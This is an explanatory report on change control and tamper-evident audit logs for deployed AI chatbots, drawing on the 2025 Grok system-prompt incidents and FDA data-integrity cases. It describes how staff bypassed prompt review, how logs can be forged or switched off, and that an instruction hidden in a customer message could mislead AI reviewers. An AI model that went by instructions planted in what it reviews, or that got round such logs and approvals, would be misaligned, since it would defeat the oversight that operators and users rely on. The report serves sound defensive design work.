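| Component | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41e7d2 | 9c41e7d2 |
| System prompt | e05b38f1 | **3a96c40d** |
| Settings | 17fd62ab | 17fd62ab |
| Harness | b8204c9e | b8204c9e |
| Serving software and precision | 62aa90d3 | 62aa90d3 |
| Safety filter | 5d73a016 | 5d73a016 |
| **Manifest** | 4be09f37 | **c2718ad5** |

Okafor changed a single character, the 3 in "30 days". That changed the prompt's hash, which altered one line of the list and so changed the manifest's hash too. An investigator who notices the new manifest hash can compare the old and new lists to find which component changed.

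A real log should keep all 64 characters. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, so among roughly 77,000 different files there is an even chance that two share a value. At 200 new files a day, a log would reach 77,000 in about 13 months.

Some prompts contain a slot for the date or the customer's name, so the final text varies between chats. The change log should hash the template, and the manifest for each response should record the values that filled the slots.

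A new hash doesn't show how much a change matters. Splitting the weights into more files changes the hash without altering any weights. The model in memory can also change while the files keep the same hash, because some serving software compresses weights as it loads them. The list therefore needs a separate item for the precision setting.

### Why a model's name does not identify it

Many developers record only the name of the model they used. Some names refer to fixed snapshots and others are aliases, and the format doesn't reliably show which. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists gpt-6-astra, which also has no date in its name, as a snapshot.

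A model alias needs a dated record of the snapshots it has pointed to. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four releases or updates of chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026, but its entries don't identify the old or new snapshot. OpenAI advises developers to use models other than chat-latest for production. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when gpt-4o had begun pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Another user replied with a list of current aliases and their snapshots, without start dates.

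In May 2025, Google redirected a dated model name to a newer model. It had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in 03-25, and on 6 May it released a newer version, 05-06. That day, Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post on Google's developer blog, that the older version "now points to the most recent version" and that developers needed to do nothing. The notice appeared near the end of the post, which was about the new model's coding ability.

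Some developers evidently missed the announcement. Techzine reported a complaint that Google had replaced the model without notice. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer described spending hours looking for a fault in their own code before finding that they had requested 03-25 but the response's version field showed 05-06.

The old name may not have led to the new model everywhere. Another developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reported that the two dated names gave completely different outputs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that sets the random draws). The developer concluded that Google had redirected 03-25 on its Gemini interface but not on Vertex. The post doesn't include the outputs, so it is weaker evidence than Google's own announcement.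 If the developer is right, a log entry with the exact model name would be ambiguous unless it also named the service.

In *Massive Regression*, another thread on the forum, a Google product manager acknowledged that developers needed enough warning of changes and promised early notice and clear rules. Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well, to gemini-2.5-pro, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* In its mid-2026 guide to model names, Google promises two weeks' notice by e-mail before a "latest" alias changes. It also says stable models "usually don't change", a weaker commitment than Anthropic's promise not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID.

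Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic warns that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same model ID and occasionally cause minor differences. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder, the part that processes pictures, without renaming the model. A company could also compress a model without renaming it. If the telephone company had stored support-7 at 8 bits and still called it support-7, customers couldn't have told from the name that the weights had changed.

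Some interfaces return a backend fingerprint, a label for the system that produced the answer. OpenAI says its version, system_fingerprint, represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with", and Microsoft documents the same field. If the fingerprint, seed and request all match, OpenAI expects the outputs to be mostly identical. But according to *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user who made the same call a hundred times in a row got up to half a dozen fingerprints, so one new fingerprint is poor evidence of an update. Different servers may have been running different configurations at once. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* notes that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one of its interfaces.

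A fingerprint also doesn't show which component changed. A manifest hash is more useful to an investigator because anyone with the components and the fixed format can recompute it.

### Signing the model

A digital signature is evidence of who produced a file. A hash alone is not, because anyone can compute one. The producer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and others check the signature with the matching public key.

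The main specification for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format in June. A separate signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. Besides the weights, the list can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If someone changes any listed file, verification fails.

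Companies can use OMS with their existing certificates or with Sigstore, whose short-lived certificates make a stolen key less useful. CoSAI recommends OMS over several alternatives. One of these, SPDX, is an international standard for listing software components, but it does more than signing a model requires.

Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and data, has adopted OMS too. These signatures protect people who download models, but a company that serves its own model can use the same method internally. CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also advises checking the signature just before loading the model into memory, and calls for a new signature after compression. The telephone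 company would therefore sign both the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of support-8, and record that the 8-bit version was made from the 16-bit one.

A valid signature is not evidence that a model is accurate or safe, as CoSAI acknowledges. It also covers only stored files. Sharif writes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that no production system signs each output to tie it to a specific model version. A customer reading an answer in the support chat therefore cannot verify which model version produced it. Including the manifest hash in each response would at least give the customer a reference to quote.

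### When the old value is sensitive

An audit trail should keep the old value readable, but sometimes an engineer changes a value because it exposes sensitive information. The system prompt may contain a password, or a real customer's address that somebody pasted in as an example. A company may also want to hide a safety filter's threshold from people who would exploit it.

If the old value is confidential, the company can encrypt it and store it separately instead of leaving the field blank, so that an investigator can still find out what was changed. The entry then needs a hash of the value, the location of the encrypted copy, the reason for withholding it and the role that can decrypt it. Someone other than the person making the change should approve the withholding, because otherwise a person could hide an unauthorised edit by marking it confidential.

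A plain hash does not hide a short value. A threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, and an employee could hash them all to see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the value before hashing it, and storing both the number and the value under restricted access.

The company should cancel a logged password at once, which makes the old text much less dangerous. Personal data may be harder to handle, because the law may require the company to erase them. If the company encrypted each sensitive value with a separate key, it can destroy that value's key and the random number. The entry would remain, with a note of who destroyed the value and why, but nobody could read the value again.

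### Reasons that explain nothing

The reason for a change is probably the easiest field to fill in badly. In its changelog, OpenAI invites developers to use chat-latest to test the "latest improvements". That wording would be almost useless in a log entry, because a reviewer can't verify "improvements" without knowing what was supposed to improve, and under the EU draft, verifying the reason for a change is a key element of an audit-trail review. The wording may be enough for a public notice, and OpenAI may keep fuller records internally.

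The word also hides that some users may lose out. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer wrote that a later Gemini version, 06-05, did far better on benchmarks but seemed worse at the developer's own work. Its summaries left out legal facts that determined who was liable. Kilpatrick had given a better kind of reason for the May version, saying it should make fewer errors when calling functions (the developer's own tools). A reviewer could test this by counting the errors before and after.

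The entry form should have fields for what was wrong before the edit and which measurement the edit is expected to change. Software can reject an empty field, and it can flag an entry whose reason is "fix typo" when the edit deletes a whole sentence. It can't stop an engineer from writing a vague reason such as "better user experience", so the approver has to send such entries back.

An incomplete reason can also mislead. If entry 1052 had mentioned only waiting times, it would have been true, but a manager deciding whether to restore high effort would not have learned that doing so would raise computing costs by a third.

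## Controlling who can make a change

A log can show that nobody approved a change, but it can't stop the change from reaching users. To prevent that, a company has to limit what each account can do. Three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed what can go wrong. Grok replies publicly to users of Musk's social network X. xAI is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

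### February 2025: an employee acts alone

In February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which VentureBeat reported included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the edit. An employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help, according to posts quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

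Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read the prompt. But users could find the line only after it had gone live. He didn't name the employee, say when the line was added, or explain why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions alone. That explanation would be the most useful of the three to anyone designing controls.

Removing the line did not bring back all the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. If a company restricts access only to the prompt, staff can still change the answers through the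 weights, filters or settings.

### May 2025: someone gets round the review

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and the name of HBO's streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder.

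xAI published an explanation the following night. VentureBeat reproduces the statement, which says that at about 3:15 a.m. an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also says that the edit had circumvented xAI's code review for prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a team that would respond to bad answers at any hour. Only the extra checks could stop an unauthorised edit. The other two measures help people notice one, and publication does so only if the published prompt keeps up with the one in use.

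The statement left out the text of the edit, how it got past review, who made it and what happened to them. It also didn't clearly say that an employee was responsible. Gizmodo noted this omission, although an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the edit to an employee. Grok also generated a reply to a user that blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

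xAI may have had good reason to withhold a name, since the person could have faced harassment. It could still have given the person's role, the exact text and the way round the review. Even the time is ambiguous, because xAI gave it in "PST" (standard time) when California was on daylight time. Read literally, the edit happened at 11:15 UTC, but if xAI meant the time on Californian clocks, it happened at 10:15. Some evidence may also have disappeared, since The Decoder reports that X seems to have deleted Grok's replies on the subject. A company may have to take harmful posts down, but it should keep copies for investigators.

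### July 2025: old instructions return

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. xAI (2025) gave a much fuller account this time. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code that helps prepare Grok's input, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m.

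To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included removing instructions. It blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. xAI deleted the old instructions, tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

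The times in this account are consistent with its statement that the update was live for 16 hours. But the account omits another change, which xAI made to Grok's published prompt just before the incident. The edit told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates this edit to Monday, 7 July, citing Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, dates it to the preceding holiday weekend.

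The two changes were therefore at most a few days apart and may have had a combined effect. xAI's experiments support its explanation, but xAI gave no figures and didn't say whether the newer lines were in the prompt during the tests. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the permission to be politically incorrect was back in the prompt by 15 July, so xAI evidently didn't think that line was the main problem.

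xAI described the tests it normally runs before a release, but not whether this update went through them. It did not identify the author or approver, or say whether the round-the-clock team promised in May had raised the alarm. Since staff saw the replies in the morning, at least three hours passed before xAI disabled the bot.

xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. Someone may have read the new code and approved it without realising that it would bring back the old instructions. To catch a fault like this, an approver needs to see the complete text that the model will receive.

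### Analysts who could switch off the audit trail

Adamson Analytical Laboratories tests drugs for other companies. The FDA inspected it in March 2021, and the resulting warning letter, *Adamson Analytical Laboratories, Inc* (2021), describes analysts who tested drugs by gas chromatography and also had administrator rights to the instruments' software. Those rights let them delete sequences of injections, change or delete test methods, and switch audit trails on and off. From at least April 2018 to February 2021, the laboratory ran its gas and liquid chromatography instruments without an active audit trail.

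The FDA does not report that any analyst deleted a bad result, but after almost three years without an audit trail, Adamson would have found it hard to show that nobody had. *Warning Letter regarding Insufficiencies Around Access Control* describes the same fault at Tismor Health and Wellness, which gave administrator privileges to analysts who ran routine tests.

The FDA had cited Adamson for a similar violation in 2016, and Adamson's managers at the time had proposed specific fixes. The laboratory changed ownership in 2018. After the 2021 inspection, it promised to take administrator rights away from analysts, but the documents it sent the FDA showed that users still had improper privileges.

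Adamson switched on its audit trails on 16 February 2021, about three weeks before the inspection, without written procedures or change control. The FDA listed this among critical changes made without the quality unit's oversight. Although the change was an improvement, without a record of it a reviewer could not easily tell which instruments it covered, what the new trails recorded or who could switch them off again. An AI company that adds logging in a hurry after an incident could have the same problem.

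### Accounts and permissions

Everyone who can change a deployment needs a personal account, because a shared login, like those at Ava Inc., would let an engineer deny having made an edit. The software should also take the author's name from the login, not from a form, because a name entered in advance is weak evidence of who did the work. Adamson's staff, for example, changed test worksheets that came with the analyst's identification already filled in.

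Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its owner's job requires. The EU's draft Annex 11 includes this principle and has managers regularly review who has access. The 2011 text mentions neither, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. Regular reviews help managers remove access that people no longer need after changing jobs. If Amina Okafor, the support engineer at the fictional telephone company, moves to marketing, Okafor should lose the right to propose edits to the chat's prompt.

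The telephone company could divide access to its support chat as follows.

| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (Amina Okafor) | Propose a new prompt | Approve or install it |
| Approver (Daniel Reyes) | Approve or reject an exact version of the billing instructions | Alter the version under review |
| Release system | Install approved versions | Write or approve a change |
| Duty engineer | Restore an earlier approved version, or switch off a feature | Install new text alone |
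| Log administrator | Manage the log's storage and decide who can read it | Change the model, prompt or settings |
| Coding agent (release-helper) | Propose changes to certain settings | Approve a change or grant access |

Whoever changes a model, prompt or setting must not also administer the log. Otherwise one person could switch off logging, edit the prompt and switch logging back on. Adamson's analysts could have done the same with a laboratory test. The FDA asked Adamson how it would make administrator privileges "fully segregated and completely independent" of laboratory staff. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the FDA's 2018 guidance defines the administrator's role broadly, to include any right to alter files and settings. An engineer who can change which events the log records has too much access, even if they can't edit its entries.

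A company with five employees may not have enough people to separate these roles. The FDA's draft guidance recognised that some manufacturers were too small to do so, but the final version dropped the passage. LexBlog interprets the removal as making the rule stricter. RAPS reports that the FDA removed the passage because its guidance on PET drugs, which doctors use in medical scans, already covered the issue. A small AI company could pay an outside firm to administer its log.

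### A second approver

xAI already had a review process, so a written rule requiring approval for every change would probably not have stopped the May edit. The release system and the servers have to enforce the rule, in five steps.

1. The editor submits a change. The system assembles the complete prompt, including any text that other code adds, and computes its hash.
2. The approver sees the old and new prompts side by side, with the test results, and approves that hash.
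3. The release system checks that the approver is authorised for this component and is not the author.
4. Each server checks the hash of the prompt it is about to use, and refuses one that nobody has approved.
5. If a server refuses a prompt, it keeps using the last approved one and alerts the duty engineer.

For prompts with slots, the servers should check the hash of the template.

The third step would have blocked the February edit. In July, either the approver would have seen the old instructions in the first two steps, or the servers would have rejected the longer prompt. It's harder to say what would have happened in May, because xAI hasn't explained how the edit got past the review. If the person who made the edit had administrator rights on the servers, they might also have been able to switch off the check. Changes to the approval rules and the list of approvers therefore need a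 second approver too.

This procedure can't stop two people who agree to break the rules. But an employee who wants to make a hidden change has to persuade a colleague, whose name will then appear in the entry.

### Accounts for automated agents

An AI agent that proposes or installs changes should have its own account and never use an engineer's login. If the agent release-helper used engineer Tom Weller's account, nobody could tell from the log which edits were the agent's and which were Weller's. The agent's access should expire when its task ends, and it should not be able to give itself more.

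Weller should not approve a change that the agent made on Weller's instructions. The release system would record two accounts, but only one person would have decided. A second AI agent should not be the only approver either. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same mistake, and an instruction hidden in a customer's message could mislead both. An AI reviewer can still be a useful extra check before a person decides.

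Having a second person approve every change could take a lot of time. Anthropic's sprint in August 2026 produced more than 200 changes a day. If each took five minutes to approve, the approvers would need almost 17 hours a day in total. A company could instead require a second person's approval only for changes to components that can affect the model's answers.

For routine automated changes, the approver can set limits in advance. For example, an approver could let a nightly routing job send between 40 and 60 per cent of questions to a cheaper model. The job could then move from 48 to 51 per cent without new approval, and the log would record the new value and the approval that covered it. If the job calculated 75 per cent, it would have to stop and wait for a person to approve the change. The limits apply to the share of questions rather than the size of each change, because otherwise the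 job could reach 75 per cent in a series of small steps.

### Urgent fixes

One objection to requiring approval is that it slows urgent safety fixes. Suppose a new release makes the support chat reveal another customer's address in one answer out of 500. At 6,000 answers an hour, the chat would leak 12 addresses an hour. If the only approver is on a two-hour flight, waiting for them would allow 24 leaks, while restoring the previous version in four minutes would probably allow one at most.

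The duty engineer should be able to restore an earlier approved version or switch off a feature without asking anyone. These actions stop the harm without adding text that nobody has reviewed. xAI did this in all three incidents in 2025. It reversed the February edit, restored the earlier prompt in May (according to The Decoder), and disabled Grok on X in July.

Sometimes the old version has the fault too, and only new text will fix it. The duty engineer then needs a second person on call, who could read a short edit and approve it within ten minutes. In the example, about two addresses would leak during that delay. If the company can't find a second person, it can switch the chat off. This may not be acceptable for a service that people rely on in an emergency, so the company should decide beforehand which services it can switch off.

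The emergency route needs limits, or an employee could use it at 3 a.m. to insert a political instruction. The system should write the log entry before the change takes effect and immediately alert someone other than the duty engineer. Emergency access should expire, perhaps after an hour. On the next working day, a reviewer uninvolved in the change should check whether it was justified and decide whether to keep the change. The FDA faulted Adamson for not committing to systematically review the changes it had already made.

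Restoring an old version can also cause harm. For example, an old safety filter may miss an attack that the new one blocks. The duty engineer should therefore check the side effects listed in the log entry before restoring a version.

The company should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If a third of all changes go through it, normal approval is probably too slow or staff are avoiding it.

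### When a senior executive orders the change

Approval works less well when the order comes from someone the approver can't refuse. Grok once told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk disliked the answer and promised to "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok then answered the same question by naming low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's.

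The New York Times tested a series of Grok's past prompts on 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's summary, updates up to 11 July 2025 had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, and some changes followed Musk's public complaints. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). The post is good evidence that he worked on the prompt personally, but not that he ordered any particular edit. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes.

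An approver who says no to an executive may also fear for their job. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that the company's leaders targeted him because he pressed for guardrails on Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim says he was fired in September 2025, before a planned presentation to those leaders about safety, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. These are allegations, but they could deter approvers whether or not they are true.

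In many companies, the approver could appeal to the board. That would be of limited use at SpaceX, xAI's parent company, where Musk's shares let him elect the directors, according to its 2026 prospectus.

If an approver's authority comes only from company policy, an executive who wants a change may be able to rewrite the policy. A drug maker's quality unit is in a stronger position because federal regulations give it the authority to reject a batch. The FDA also told Adamson that its executive management remained responsible for fixing the faults.

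Technical controls can still make such an order harder to hide. The executive's account should have no access to the live prompt, so that a second person has to make the edit and a third has to approve it. The author field in the log entry should also name whoever ordered the change. If the approver refused, the executive could overrule them only by signing the entry and giving a reason, and the refusal would stay in the log.

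An investigator could use records like these to check a statement such as Babuschkin's that Musk was not involved in the February edit. A spoken order would appear in them only if the employee who received it wrote it down. The entry form should therefore include a required question: "Did anyone tell you to make this change?"

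## Protecting the log from the people who run it

On 17 September 2025, FDA inspectors gave the managers of an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in Dehradun, India, a Form 483 about changes to signed batch records. Quality assurance staff had asked the supplier of the plant's record-keeping software by e-mail to make the changes, and it did. The supplier had also built the audit trail, which had no entry for a signature that the supplier had replaced.

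That signature belonged to the employee who had dispensed packaging material for a batch of tablets. According to the FDA's form, a quality assurance staff member wrote to the supplier, "As discussed, pls do the needful for BPCR" (the batch production control record), and later sent a screenshot of the signed page. After two reminders, the supplier replied that it had finished. The record now showed a different employee's code next to the original signature time.

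Another request came with a spreadsheet of old and new values for a series of batches, including signature times, material weights and tablet counts. The official audit trail did not record these changes. Staff also had the supplier of the document control system change the date on which an approved procedure took effect, again without an entry in the audit trail. The plant used the same platform for complaints, reports of side effects and change control.

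Much of the evidence came from e-mails. The sender had deleted the message naming the operators to be switched, but a colleague who was copied on it still had it. Staff had also sent instructions from group accounts with shared passwords and deleted some of those messages.

The form states that its observations are not a final decision about the plant's compliance. *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), the FDA's warning letter of 30 March, confirmed the main observation, that the supplier had changed batch records at the request of quality assurance with no entry in the audit trail. In November 2023, Intas had already received a warning letter for similar violations, according to RAPS's *FDA warns three firms for GMP violations, cites Incyte for misleading claims*.

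Intas replied that it had stopped making such requests and that the supplier had only corrected inaccuracies. The second claim may be true, but the batch record contained no note of the change, so a reviewer could not check. The FDA called the reply inadequate, partly because Intas sent no records of interviews with the staff involved and had not looked at its correspondence with other software suppliers. Intas also promised to review the audit trails of all its US batches. That review could not find changes the trails had never recorded, and the FDA asked for the suppliers' messages to be compared with the trails.

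Neither document explains how the supplier avoided the audit trail. The supplier may have edited the database directly, since an audit trail built into an application often records only changes made through that application. A database administrator, a cloud provider or the developer of the logging software might be able to bypass an AI company's audit trail in the same way.

### Clocks set back and data without a copy

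The FDA's *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co* (2017), a warning letter about a late 2016 inspection of a plant in Qinhuangdao, China, says that analysts admitted setting back the clocks on their liquid chromatography systems and repeating tests without documenting why. They overwrote or deleted the first results, and the firm reported only the passing ones. Setting back the clock can give a repeat test an earlier timestamp, so that it passes for the original.

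The analysts shared a login, so nobody could trace a clock change to one person. Seven of the systems had their audit trails switched off, but at least one trail was evidently running, because inspectors found the clock changes in audit trail data. The firm promised to lock the date and time settings. The FDA replied that the firm had not said who held administrator rights, and whoever holds them can presumably unlock the settings.

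The agency had already put the firm on import alert in March 2017. *FDA Warns Chinese API Maker for Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the alert alarmed the World Health Organization (WHO) because the firm was the only supplier WHO had prequalified for the active ingredient of the emergency contraceptive levonorgestrel. WHO had received no reports of poor quality in the drug.

Fareva Amboise runs a French plant that fills vials with sterile medicines and uses particle counters to check that the air around the open vials is clean. The FDA's *Fareva Amboise* (2026), a warning letter dated 10 April, says that operators could change the counters' dates and alarm limits without restriction, though it doesn't say that anyone had changed a date. The plant also had no copies of some of its data.

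The counters' memories held several readings above the limit for the cleanest area. The plant could not find the original printouts of these readings, and the batch records contained only the passing retests. The FDA wrote that this "appears to be data suppression". The readings in memory were therefore the only evidence of the failures, and they did not go back far because a supplier had deleted all the earlier data while calibrating the equipment. The plant had no backup. The FDA didn't suggest in its letter that the supplier meant to hide anything, but nobody can now check whether the deleted data included more failures.

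### Storage that refuses changes

Write-once storage lets users add data but prevents them from changing or deleting it before a set date. If the Dehradun system had saved each signed page in such storage, outside the supplier's control, the supplier could have added a corrected page but not replaced the original. The deleted readings at Amboise would also have survived if the counters had sent each one to the storage immediately.

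This protection depends on who controls the storage itself. Someone with access to the disks can destroy them, or copy the log to new disks with a few entries altered. Staff who can set the storage's clock may also be able to move it forward past the expiry date and then delete what they like.

### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes an alteration visible even if the storage allows it. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

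cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

In the telephone company's log, the hash for entry 1049 depends on entry 1048, the hash for 1050 depends on both, and so on. If someone rewrites the reason in entry 1048, its hash changes and the hashes recorded for later entries no longer match.

A careful forger would recompute every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries within seconds, and the new chain would be as consistent as the old one. Only someone who kept a hash from the original chain where the forger can't reach it can detect the forgery. A hash chain that never leaves the company's servers therefore offers little protection against the people who run them.

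Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an entry belongs to the chain, an outsider needs a hash for every entry after it. In a log of about a million entries, checking one entry takes half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes.

### A Merkle tree worked by hand

A Merkle tree solves the second problem by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

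The method is easier to follow with a toy hash simple enough to work out on paper. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose a log has seven entries, whose own hashes are 12, 45, 83, 27, 64, 91 and 56.

| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| 3–4 | 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438 | 38 |
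| 5–6 | 3 × 64 + 7 × 91 = 829 | 29 |
| 1–4 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419 | 19 |
| 5–7 | 3 × 29 + 7 × 56 = 479 | 79 |
| 1–7 (the root) | 3 × 19 + 7 × 79 = 610 | 10 |

Entry 7 has no partner, so its hash moves up a level unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes an example tree with the same shape. It specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In this design, the software adds one prefix before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, because otherwise a forger might pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

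Suppose an auditor has the root, 10, and a copy of entry 4, which hashes to 27. To show that the entry is in the log, the company supplies three numbers: 83 (entry 3), 51 (entries 1–2) and 79 (entries 5–7). The auditor combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, then 19 with 79 to get 10, which matches the root. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, so the company can prove to a customer that one change is in the log without revealing the rest.

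If someone changes entry 4 and its hash becomes 28, the values above it become 45 and 68, and the root becomes 57. Anyone who kept the old root will notice that the two roots don't match.

The root also changes whenever the log grows, so a new root doesn't by itself prove tampering. Suppose the auditor noted a root of 19 on Monday, when the log had four entries. By Friday the log has seven entries and a root of 10. The company supplies one number, 79, and the auditor checks that 19 and 79 combine to give 10. This shows that Monday's four entries are unchanged and the company has only added to them. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

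This arithmetic is so simple that the company could cheat by working backwards. After altering entry 4, it could offer 0 instead of 79, because 3 × 19 + 7 × 0 gives the new root of 57. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

The proofs stay small as the log grows, because each doubling of the log adds only one level of pairing. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so the company proves that an entry is present by supplying 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log of that size, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, based on the upper limit that Laurie and colleagues give.

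A company that makes 200 changes a day would take almost 14 years to log a million of them, so a plain chain might be good enough for the change log alone. But if the support chat gives 6,000 answers an hour and the company logs a manifest for each, it will log a million manifests in just under a week. A customer who wants to check one answer will then need the tree.

### Getting the time from someone else

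A tree or chain fixes the order of entries but not their times. To establish the times, the company can send each new root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. If the chromatography systems in Qinhuangdao had sent such a service a hash of each result as soon as it was ready, setting back the laboratory's clock would have hidden very little, because the repeat test would have had a later outside timestamp than the test it replaced. The hash of the first result would also have remained after the analysts deleted the data.

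A timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but the company could have written the entry a week earlier and held it back. To prove an earliest time as well, the software can include the most recent outside timestamp in each entry, since nobody could have predicted its signature. If an entry contains a timestamp from 16:15 and the service signs the resulting root at 16:25, somebody finished the entry within those ten minutes.

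A timestamping service normally signs whatever hash it receives, so a company could prepare two versions of its log, have both timestamped and later present whichever suited it.

### Copies that survive the original

A hash can show that an entry is missing, but it can't restore it. To do that, the company needs a copy that is out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. If one disk mirrors another, a deletion on the first is repeated on the second. A backup on another server doesn't protect the log from an administrator who controls both servers. The deleted e-mail at Dehradun survived in a colleague's inbox, which its sender may have been unable to clear.

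Records are particularly at risk during maintenance. The data at Amboise disappeared during a calibration, and the Qinhuangdao firm admitted that "some data was deleted" when it installed a network version of its chromatography software in January 2016. Staff should copy the records before anyone services or upgrades the system that holds them, and then try restoring the copy.

If the AI company encrypts the log first, an outside company can hold a copy without being able to read it. But the host could lose the copy, and the AI company could lose the key or claim to have lost it. A court or an auditor could hold a second key.

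If a log contains only hashes and the originals are stored elsewhere, an AI company should save the full text of a prompt before logging its hash. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small service for looking up people's encryption keys that saves each original before adding its hash to the log. If the service lost an original, outsiders could not distinguish the loss from a refusal to hand over something incriminating.

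### Witnesses outside the company

Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specify, deals with a similar trust problem. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that a website is genuine, and an authority can issue a certificate to an impostor by mistake or on purpose. Under this system, authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Website owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners didn't request. Browsers can refuse a certificate that comes without a log's signed promise to include it.

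The log must keep that promise within a fixed time limit, and the root it serves can be as old as that limit. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice the limit, or two days if the limit is 24 hours, before anyone can find it in the log. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for only 16 hours, so a log of AI changes would need a much shorter limit.

The specification acknowledges that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. In the toy example, the company could give its regulator the root 10 and its customers the root 57. Each group would find its own version consistent, however often it checked. People could detect the split by comparing roots, but the specification leaves open how they should do this and says that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

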